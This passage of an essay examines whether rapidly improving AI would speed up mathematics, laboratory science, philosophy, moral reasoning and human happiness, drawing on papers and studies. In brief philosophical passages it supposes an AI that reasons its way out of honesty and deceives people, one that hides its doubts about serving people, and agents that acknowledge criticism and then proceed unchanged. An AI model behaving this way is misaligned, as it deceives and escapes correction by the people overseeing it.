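This gap can close quickly. The October release also included a proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through it within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It probably helped that OpenAI had people edit the write-up to make it readable. Still, "doing mathematics" now looks like at least two abilities, since AI has improved very steeply at proving theorems but less at explaining them to people.

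It is also unclear how much of this progress comes from new ideas rather than sheer labour. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no such starting point for the harder half of the problem and guesses that its solution is "pretty far off". Such guesses have been unreliable lately. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

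Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. The worry is reasonable, because in the training experiments, training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics much more readily than in logic and puzzles. The 2026 results are strong evidence that mathematical ability, which people care about, can rise steeply along with AI's ability to do AI research, but mathematics was always the most favourable case.

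### Laboratory science

Unlike a proof, which contains all the evidence for its conclusion, a laboratory discovery depends on observations that someone has to make, so it can be hard to tell what a machine contributed. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have identified something in those findings that the group had missed, but the discovery alone doesn't show how to divide the credit. A fairer test would give an AI system and several human teams the same data, ask each for a prediction, and have a separate laboratory check the predictions.

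AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a clearer success. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes is in some ways equivalent to millions of years of work by laboratory researchers. But biologists had spent decades determining protein structures by experiment, so AlphaFold had many correct answers to learn from and its developers could check its predictions. Most other questions in biology have fewer known answers to use in these ways.

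Most laboratory work also requires choosing which experiment to do next. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a test of this skill. An agent gets a sample of unknown material, the results of one heating experiment, and a simulator of how heat moves through the sample. The agent may design four more experiments. It must then estimate properties such as conductivity, with 95 percent intervals, and predict a measurement that it isn't allowed to make. The simulator may be wrong without the agent being told, for example because the sample contains a glued joint or loses heat through its sides.

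When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Some other recent Claude models were reliable only when they reasoned at the greatest length. So the best models can detect when a trusted tool is wrong, which is a large part of experimental skill. However, heat conduction is well understood and fairly few things can go wrong with it, whereas researchers modeling a living cell often don't know what their model leaves out.

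Experimenters also have to learn from their own attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a test in which models repeatedly played a complicated board game. As of July, Epoch had seen little evidence that they improved with experience. Newer models may do better, but this weakness would matter more in a laboratory than in mathematics, where a model can often make a lot of progress by combining what it already knows.

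### A century of progress in ten years

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the best-known argument that AI would speed up science as a whole. They claim that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They reason mostly about the quantity of research:

1. The amount of thinking that people put into research grows by about 4 percent a year.
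2. AI's research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who could do the same work, grows about 25-fold a year. Running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold.
3. At some point AI's effort will equal that of all human researchers. From then on, AI will determine how fast the total grows.
4. Even if AI progress slows down a lot, the total will grow by far more than a century in a decade requires.

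MacAskill and Moorhouse consider step 3 likely within twenty years. In their conservative scenario for the decade after it, companies can no longer train bigger models, AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, and the other trends slow down. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

Ideas get harder to find and researchers partly duplicate each other's work, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. Their conservative scenario exceeds this by enough to yield over three hundred years' worth of progress.

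The result doesn't depend much on how strong these two effects are. Tadepalli's growth equation represents the first with β and the second with a λ below 1. Suppose that research effort has long grown by 4 percent a year and that technology has advanced at a steady pace. Without duplication (λ = 1), making a century of progress in a decade takes roughly a 900-fold increase in effort. With λ at one half, it takes about a 27,000-fold increase. β doesn't change these figures, because a higher β also slows the normal progress that counts as a century's worth. Even with λ at one half, a ten-million-fold increase in effort produces about 220 years of progress in the decade.

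Sceptics therefore need a different objection from the familiar one that ideas are getting harder to find. One is that the calculation treats research as only thinking, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. Research also involves mixing chemicals, building prototypes, and waiting for mice to age.

### Work that cannot be sped up

Amdahl's law, which limits how much AI can accelerate AI research, applies to the rest of science too. If a share f of the work keeps its old speed and the rest becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

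1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast. If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, the limit is fivefold, however able the machines are at everything else.

| Share of the work that keeps its old speed | Overall speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | If the rest is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
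| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Making a century of scientific progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up. A project can't speed up that much if a tenth or more of its work still takes as long as before. If 5 percent of the work does, the rest has to go 19 times as fast.

To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse require research effort to grow ten times more, about 10,000-fold in all. This would be a generous allowance if experiments only slowed progress by some factor. But under Amdahl's law, they limit the total speed-up, however much thinking is added. If a fifth of the work keeps its old speed, a trillion times the effort brings less than a fivefold speed-up.

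Their better reply is that the slow share isn't fixed. Suppose a laboratory tests twelve alloys in its only furnace, one a month. With twelve furnaces, it would have all the results in a month instead of a year. Adding furnaces doesn't work if each recipe depends on the last result, but researchers who chose more informative tests might need three rounds instead of twelve. Choosing those tests is an intellectual skill, so better AI should help. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that when experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant, it makes sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to planning experiments and analysing the data. Researchers could also get more out of old data, and robots could eventually run many more experiments.

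In some fields, simulations could replace experiments altogether. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention biochemistry, materials science and robotics, among others. But a simulation can only be as good as the knowledge behind it, and people usually do experiments because they lack that knowledge. The heat test that Clark describes suggests that an AI system could instead do most of the work in simulation and use a few real experiments to find out where the simulation is wrong. This would greatly reduce the number of experiments in well-understood fields, but not in those where the simulation is wrong about nearly everything.

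Some experiments would still take years. If a drug is supposed to prevent heart attacks over ten years, testing that directly takes ten years. Doctors could measure cholesterol after a few months instead, but they would first need to know that lower cholesterol means fewer heart attacks for this kind of drug.

The economist Charles Jones describes the same problem in whole economies, where he calls the slow steps weak links. When a result depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another, the worst-performing tasks limit the total, however cheap the others become. Amdahl's law is the extreme case in which σ, Tadepalli's measure of how far tasks can make up for one another, is 0. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 for AI research, the fivefold limit would rise to about sixtyfold. That value may not hold for medicine, because planning can make up for a shortage of processors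 more easily than for a shortage of patients.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, enough progress in mathematics, computer science, economic theory and computational biology could add up to a century's worth. This defends the claim as they state it, but makes the claim less important. For someone with Parkinson's disease, a hundred years of progress in number theory is no substitute for ten years of progress in neurology. If H is the ability to cure diseases, gains in H depend on the speed of the slowest step on the way to a cure, and that step can hardly speed up even when average progress across science is very fast.

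### Difficulty and direction

People who expect an intelligence explosion often predict specific inventions soon after it, such as Dyson swarms, which are huge numbers of solar collectors around a star. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, expects a civilisation of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho quote her and argue that such claims often rest only on how capable AI will become, with no serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build. They want forecasters to make engineering estimates with explicit assumptions about what AI can do.

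At 90 percent of the speed of light, a spacecraft has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy per kilogram, or about 32 terawatt-hours. A one-tonne craft would therefore need roughly as much energy as the world's annual electricity generation, even with a perfect engine. Better AI could design the engine, but it can't lower this figure. Someone would have to build the energy supply first, and how long that takes depends on mines, factories and launch sites. Cotra's timetable could still be right, but it requires an extremely fast industrial expansion as well as brilliant designers, and one can argue about the two separately.

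For other inventions, the same exercise might favour the optimists. A new algorithm needs no mines or factories, and a new material may need only a few successful experiments before people can start making it. An estimate would have to list the steps for each invention and how long each step would take once design takes no time.

AI may also change which questions scientists work on. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a range of topics about 5 percent narrower, and with less engagement between scientists. Part of the difference in publications and citations may exist because productive scientists take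 up new tools first. Many of the papers predate language models, so today's tools might have different effects.

If AI works best on topics with a lot of data, scientists who want results have a reason to move to those topics, which would explain the narrowing. A five percent loss is small, and a thousandfold increase in research could easily make up for it if even a little of the new effort went to neglected questions. But AI systems built to get good scores would have the same reason as people to favor questions with plenty of data and quick answers. Patients with a rare disease that has no good animal model could then wait nearly as long for a treatment as they do now, because nobody assigned any of the new researchers to it.

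## Philosophy and moral judgement

Philosophy depends little on experiments, so the slow steps that limit laboratory science barely affect it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives this as a reason to expect fast progress once machines are good at the subject. Mathematics depends just as little on experiments, and it advanced enormously in 2026. But philosophers have no equivalent of Lean, the software mathematicians can use to check proofs, for checking arguments about justice or consciousness.

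### No agreed sign of a right answer

Much of philosophy is working out how a familiar idea applies to an unfamiliar case. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes the usual method. Someone proposes an analysis, for example that knowledge is justified true belief, and tests it on a case. Suppose a man reads the time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. His belief is true and he has good reason to trust the clock, but most people would say he doesn't know the time. A philosopher can then change the analysis, or keep it and give up the intuition. The aim is a "reflective equilibrium", in which principles and judgements about cases fit together as well as possible. Two careful philosophers can reach different equilibria, and there is no further procedure for deciding between them.

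The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, calls philosophy the opposite of mathematics in how its disputes end. A proof ends a mathematical dispute, after perhaps a round or two of corrections, but no fixed number of rounds of argument is sure to end a philosophical one. He compares philosophy to a computer that can change answers it has already printed. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is correct, but someone watching the printout never knows whether the current answer is the last one.

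Other subjects also make claims that nobody can check yet, but they usually allow an indirect test. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2040 today, but people can grade the same forecaster on older questions or ones with a shorter horizon. Carlsmith points out that ethics never provides such feedback. Historians can record how moral opinion changed and where people came to agree, but agreement does not settle whether that view is right.

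The text that language models learn from is also full of unresolved disputes. One is over Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about rational choice. A predictor with an excellent record has prepared two boxes, one open and one closed, and you can take both or only the closed one. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People disagree about which choice is rational.

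Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, which gives these expected winnings:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can change. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed one contains. Philosophers agree on the arithmetic in both cases but disagree about which quantity a rational person should maximise. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39 percent favoured taking two boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one. A model that learns to predict what philosophers write can learn to argue well for both answers without learning which is correct.

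AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* argues that people have failed to expand or automate work on philosophy and wisdom because neither has a working definition. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an attempt at philosophy has succeeded.

### Minds better suited to the subject

Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human cortex is badly suited to it. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs that can only just walk on their hind legs. If he is right, a mind slightly better suited to philosophy might go much further than ours. A commenter on one of Dai's posts similarly suggested that, since some animals manage a little technology but none manage philosophy, humans may have only just crossed the threshold for it and have a lot of room for improvement. The commenter called these intuitions extremely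 fragile and probably wrong.

But slow progress has other possible causes. Some of the questions may have no answers, or thinkers may go wrong because nothing corrects their mistakes. The history of mathematics supports the last explanation. Evolution didn't shape the cortex for number theory either, yet mathematicians, who could check their proofs, have made steady progress for over two thousand years. If missing feedback is the main obstacle, a better mind would face the same obstacle.

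Philosophy's record may also look worse than it is. Questions tend to leave philosophy once people find a reliable method for answering them, as the questions of physics did, which leaves philosophy with the questions that still lack one.

Chalmers is hopeful too. He expects superintelligent beings to have insights that nobody has anticipated, and thinks this may be the best hope for progress on the problem of consciousness. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan had suggested that such beings might come to see philosophical questions quite differently from us. Chalmers noted that they seemed to hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan himself likes best. He joked that, by the same reasoning, they would certainly be dualists, who believe, as Chalmers does, that consciousness is something over and above the physical.

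The real difficulty behind his joke is that people tend to expect better minds to agree with them, so agreement is a poor test of a better mind. Yet people may struggle to tell whether a conclusion that nobody anticipated is an insight or a mistake. A podcast episode from Forethought raises the worry that people will select against moral conclusions that strike them as weird, and so lock in something mediocre.

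Another optimistic argument starts from the premise that philosophy is a science. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the view of Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. If he is right, AI systems that can automate science and mathematics should also be able to automate philosophy, with many copies working on small problems at once.

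The post's author nevertheless thinks Dai is more likely to be right. Dai wrote in 2023 that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to suit both. A reply to the post adds that logic and set theory give a formal account of mathematics, and that philosophy has nothing remotely similar. I don't think the lack of a formal account settles much, since people could check Euclid's proofs long before anyone formalised logic. The more serious difference is that philosophy has no agreed way to check its arguments.

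### Proposals for training a machine philosopher

Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60 percent that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. The main argument is an analogy with humans, who know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false traces of a longer past. Evolution never selected for getting Newcomb's problem right, but it produced a general faculty of reason, and philosophical ability came with it. Superintelligence might bring philosophical ability in the same way.

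This is the "deep" world again, in which one underlying ability improves all the others. Bentham's Bulldog admits that better reasoning may or may not improve moral judgement, because it may only make a thinker's beliefs more consistent. A thinker who starts from bad premises could then become perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

If the ability doesn't come by itself, developers would have to train for it. One plan uses people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. The best of those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. In the Forethought episode, Fin Moorhouse doubts that this would work well enough. As in Chalmers's first premise, the link has to hold at every step. If each generation of graders kept only 95 percent of the last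 one's ability to tell good reasoning from bad, and gained nothing new, the twentieth would have about 36 percent of the original ability.

Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, has a plan that avoids the ladder. Developers build many systems that reason in different ways. Some trust intuition more, others prefer simple theories, and others weigh evidence differently. Developers then find out which systems do best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in forecasting or physics, and ask those systems the philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan, though it assumes that systems that reason well about checkable questions also reason well about everything else. Two systems might forecast equally well while one holds that only pleasure matters and the other that promises matter too, so developers couldn't use their forecasting records to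 choose between them.

One could also look for answers on which very different systems agree. Agreement would be decent evidence if the systems had reached their views independently, but models that learned from the same books may share the same errors. Dai, answering a similar proposal, adds that all the models could fail on classes of problems that nobody has yet thought to test.

### Reasons to expect a lag

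Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: people propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and they change over time in ways that affect how they do both. Machine learning might capture the evaluation, since developers can collect people's verdicts on arguments and search for the arguments that score highest. But there is little data on how people arrive at new ideas, and nobody can observe the changes inside a thinker. Dai sees no way to be confident that a system without those two parts would reach conclusions close to those human philosophy would have reached.

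Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) explains why this matters to him. He thinks a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people can't yet answer. He lists five ways in which it might still turn out well:

- People solve the important problems first and program the solutions into AI.
- They learn how philosophical reasoning works, as well as they know how mathematical reasoning works, and program that in. Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy.
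- AI systems learn philosophical reasoning from people, or consult simulations of people.
- Everyone stops technological progress after AI arrives but before space colonisation, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
- AI systems stay under their users' control, and enough users care about getting philosophy right in the end.

Dai expects something to go wrong on each route. A commenter was most hopeful about the last route, and suggested that obedient AI could help with metaphilosophy. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem, so machines that are bad at philosophy won't be much help with it.

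Their exchange also produced a clear example of a correlation obstacle. Companies may spend far more on technical ability than on philosophical ability because customers pay for the first. AI systems could then be better than people at both and still have a lower ratio of philosophical to technical ability. This could result from spending alone, rather than from anything about the nature of intelligence. The training experiments suggested that some skills improve much only with direct training, and a skill that nobody pays for may get none.

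MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave many hard questions to later and better AI systems. They argue that some need answers sooner, because the decisions come before those systems exist or because early choices are hard to undo. Their examples include rules for settling space and the legal status of digital minds. Chalmers's proof leaves out this issue of timing. Even if philosophical ability loosely tracks the ability to do AI research, it could arrive after the decisions people needed it for.

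### Philosophy that people would endorse

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two things an AI system needs: the *capability* to do the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and the *disposition* to do that sort rather than some other.

Carlsmith expects AI to become capable at philosophy eventually, because a system that is better than people across the board is better at philosophy too. That is true, but it assumes, as Good's definition did, that the system is better at everything. It doesn't show whether a machine that is superb at AI research will also be good at philosophy. Carlsmith adds that the capability might come late and need special training data, and that people might want it early.

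Carlsmith calls the philosophy he has in mind "human-like" because he suspects that some philosophical questions have no objectively correct answer. When people consider whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, for example, they extend their existing moral ideas in one way, but another way might be just as rational. They may still care a lot that AI extends those ideas the way they do. Teaching AI ethics would then be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics. People also differ in how they reflect, and Carlsmith deliberately leaves open whose way AI should follow.

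On this view, the answers are facts about what people would endorse. A clever system could learn such facts, so the answers become easier for AI to find, but it is harder to see why AI would act on them.

Carlsmith doesn't think most philosophical mistakes would be disastrous. People already make them all the time, on questions from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person, and society keeps functioning. It also doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. Carlsmith had argued in a November 2025 essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that AI with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

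His main exception is manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is wrong, but they have no good account of which emotional appeals or ways of framing a choice are acceptable. An AI system that can predict exactly how people will respond to each sentence would face this question constantly. Often it couldn't ask them, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. Even when it could ask, it might predict that a person would approve under one wording and refuse under another, so its choice of wording would decide the answer.

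### What the tests measure

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Because these problems lack agreed answers, they wrote two kinds of question. Capability questions have an answer that everyone accepts, such as what evidential decision theory recommends in a particular case. Attitude questions are about what to do where experts disagree. The models they tested, from several companies, varied a lot in their attitudes, though attitudes were consistent across types of question. Models that scored higher on capability tended to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

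The better models may lean this way because they reason well enough to find the truth, or because they had similar training and absorbed more of the same writing. The largest group of philosophers in the 2020 survey leaned the other way. Because the scores measure how well models understand the theories, they can't show which theory is right.

A larger test suggests that moral reasoning is only weakly linked to the abilities that developers usually measure. *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for a good response, such as whether it notices the relevant considerations and weighs them against each other. A model can meet the criteria without reaching a particular verdict. Models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't predict their results on MoReBench, and neither did the usual relation between model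 size and performance. This is some of the best evidence for a correlation obstacle in this area. However, models have changed a great deal since then, and the criteria reflect their writers' views of good moral reasoning.

Readers' impressions of the models are more favourable. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in The New York Times. One writer, Bentham's Bulldog, has the impression that current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students in the subject. Both kinds of judgement mostly reflect how well the models present an argument.

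Other results give reason to doubt the conclusions behind that skill. Cheung, Maier and Lieder, in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. If a model answers "no" both when asked whether to keep a promise and when asked whether to break it, at least one answer must be wrong, so the fault can be detected without knowing the right answer. Consistency tests like this are useful, but a model could pass all of them and still hold terrible views.

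A harder test could use a dispute that has died down. Logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or testable by observation. Most philosophers later gave the view up, partly because it seems to fail its own test. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1930 and see whether it finds the objections that persuaded philosophers, though they would still be treating today's consensus as the truth.

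Wisdom in action is even harder to measure, because a wise adviser also has to notice that a situation raises a moral question and then act on it. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly answered their AI reviewer's objections with caveats. An agent could respond to moral criticism in much the same way, discussing the objections very well and then going ahead with its original plan.

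### Whether better reasoning brings better motives

For most of his 2010 paper, Chalmers follows David Hume in treating intelligence and values as independent, so that a system with any degree of intelligence and rationality could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality rises with intelligence, an intelligence explosion would bring what Chalmers calls a "morality explosion". The resulting machines would be as far beyond us in goodness as in intelligence, and so presumably benign.

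Chalmers notes several ways this reasoning can fail. Greater intelligence may not bring greater rationality. Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and that kind needn't increase with skill at designing machines. Even if intelligence does limit which values a system can have, it may not make moral values more likely. For instance, a very intelligent system might drop one of two conflicting goals, which would make its values more consistent without making them kinder.

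Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain. Engineers can, at least on a small scale, build a system that stores its goals separately from its reasoning. But he doubts that every AI must work that way, and it isn't obvious that people do. Language models don't have a separate list of goals that developers can write in and leave alone. The same training shapes what they say about ethics and how they behave, so the two could influence each other.

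Bostrom defends a Humean position he calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. This is a claim about what is possible, so it could be true even if the training companies use nearly always produced intelligent systems with decent goals, or nearly always produced systems with bad ones.

A little evidence about people comes from Schwitzgebel and Rust's *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), which surveyed American professors about their views and conduct. Sixty percent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much less than the 45 percent among professors outside philosophy. On most of the other matters the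 study covered, from voting to answering students' emails, ethicists behaved about the same as other professors. Years of moral reasoning seem to have changed what the ethicists believed far more than what they did. The result doesn't carry over directly to machines, which may lack professors' appetites and habits, but it is evidence against a strong automatic link between moral reasoning and conduct.

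If Hume is right, good motives have to come from the builders. In Chalmers's terms, they belong under H′, and someone has to decide to build them into every generation. Chalmers expects AI systems to pass on their values if they value doing so, but he says this might fail in an emergency, if saving the world required a powerful successor before there was time to get its values right. Even a system without hostile values would give people little reason to expect to survive in the long run if it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence.

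A Kantian world has its own risks, because later systems might decide that the values people gave them are irrational and reject them. Carlsmith mentions a system that starts out committed to honesty but reflects further and decides, perhaps through good reasoning, that honesty is misguided or outweighed. It then begins to deceive people.

*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that developers can't easily make an AI system both aligned and good at philosophy. Philosophers disagree about what values are, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about it. Under some of the possibilities, doing what humans want isn't always right. For example, there may be an objective morality that people often get wrong. An AI system that takes such possibilities seriously can't be fully sure that it should serve people. Training it to be sure may therefore make it worse at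 philosophy or teach it to hide its doubts.

A commenter on that essay suggests dividing the work among systems that do philosophical research without acting on it, systems that plan on behalf of people or institutions, and systems that simply follow instructions. This might well remove much of the conflict. But people would then have to decide which of the systems' philosophical conclusions to act on, and better philosophy from the systems would not by itself improve people's judgement about that.

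## Happiness and welfare

Chalmers finds it "not especially plausible" that AI systems that are better at designing other AI systems would also be happier. A rapid rise in happiness would therefore probably depend on these systems choosing to build happy successors.

AI companies may have little reason to make their models happy. Training a model to program also improves its mathematics somewhat, and both skills are useful for building the next model. The model's happiness doesn't help with that unless happier models work better.

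People alive today are not part of the chain of machines, so the machines could become enormously happy without making any person happier. If we care about human happiness, H has to be something like how much a machine can improve the lives of the people around it.

### What welfare consists of

Welfare, or wellbeing, is whatever is good for someone in itself, not just as a means to something else. Philosophers disagree about what that is. As The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* explains, hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of suffering, while desire theorists think it is getting what you want, however you feel about it. A third group holds that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

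Each account implies a different link to G. For a hedonist, a machine that feels nothing has no welfare, however able it is, and technology helps people only by changing how they feel. The link is most direct for a desire theorist, because more able systems are better at getting things. Even so, people's wants may grow as fast as their means. On an objective list theory, the link depends on the good, since rapid progress in science would bring knowledge but might do nothing for friendship.

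Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening and feels less lonely. A hedonist counts this as a gain. For a desire theorist, it depends on whether the widower wanted conversation or someone to care about him. Someone who counts friendship as a good in itself might say he still lacks a friend.

The choice of an account of welfare also affects which machines could have it. In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems may have welfare, partly because they seem to have desires that events can satisfy or frustrate.

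### More software, but no more use of it

Better AI can help people by producing more useful things. That may raise incomes, and higher incomes may make people happier. Software is a good place to check whether AI leads to more useful things, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year may have used it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

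| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 1.3 times |

Code commits rose by 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who still have to review the code and prepare the releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. Tadepalli preferred 0.61 for σ, the corresponding elasticity in AI research, so people seem to be a tighter bottleneck in software than he assumes they are in research.

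They also examined four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four. But the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of them, and a larger share of apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

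The study is observational, and developers may adopt new tools just before they get busy. The researchers checked for this in several ways, such as confirming that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. A more serious gap is that the marketplaces exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI may help most. Downloads are also a crude measure of welfare, since an app that helps a few hundred people manage a rare disease may do more good than a popular game.

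### Income and happiness

Even if AI makes a country much richer, its people may not become much happier. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, yet happiness doesn't rise over the years as incomes grow. Easterlin and O'Connor (2025) say in *The Easterlin Paradox* that people in richer countries are also happier than people in poorer countries at any one time.

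The usual explanation is that people judge their lives by comparison. If your salary doubles and your neighbours' salaries don't, you feel better off, but if everyone's doubles, your relative position stays the same. People also get used to what they have.

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the Easterlin paradox in 2008. They found that happiness rises with economic growth over time, and that more money doesn't stop helping beyond any particular income. On their account, happiness rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of happiness. *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox, Again*, published by Brookings, argues that Easterlin found no effect because he combined surveys with different questions, such as an American one about happiness and a Japanese one about "circumstances at home".

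In the latest defence, *The Easterlin Paradox* (2026), Easterlin's co-author Kelsey O'Connor argues that many critics test the short-run link between income and happiness instead of the long-run one. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a short series of data shows it rising with income even if there is no long-run link. Testing for a long-run link requires comparing long-run trends across many countries, and in that comparison countries that grew faster did not become reliably happier. Growth also did not help more in poor countries, contrary to what a logarithmic link would imply. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but its average life satisfaction fell.

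O'Connor's argument about method is the stronger one, and his work with Easterlin uses large international surveys, which weakens the objection about mismatched questions. But some of their choices are debatable. They analyse 13 formerly communist countries separately because the data for those countries begin after the collapse of communism and cover only the recovery. This is reasonable, but it excludes a group of countries where incomes and happiness rose together from the main test.

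Even at the largest effect that Easterlin and O'Connor estimate, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point on a scale of about ten. But an intelligence explosion might add far more than one percentage point. If incomes grew by 22 percent a year instead of 2 percent, they would grow as much in a decade as they normally do in a century. The same estimate would then imply a gain of about two points in that decade, which would be an enormous improvement. However, no country in the data has grown at anything like that rate for a decade, and the true effect may be zero.

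The surveys also can't show an explosion in happiness, because their scale has a maximum. A country that averages 7 out of 10 can gain at most 3 points, however good life becomes. Chalmers's conclusion requires happiness far beyond human levels, and nobody knows what a measure of that would look like.

Happiness rose over long periods in most of the countries studied. Easterlin credited full employment and social safety nets, and other researchers have found that happiness is more likely to rise with growth where inequality isn't increasing and people's trust in each other isn't declining. If they are right, the effect of AI on human happiness depends heavily on who gets the income and who keeps their job, and making AI more capable doesn't determine either.

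### Chatbots and loneliness

AI can also affect people's feelings directly. In 2025 OpenAI and MIT published a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

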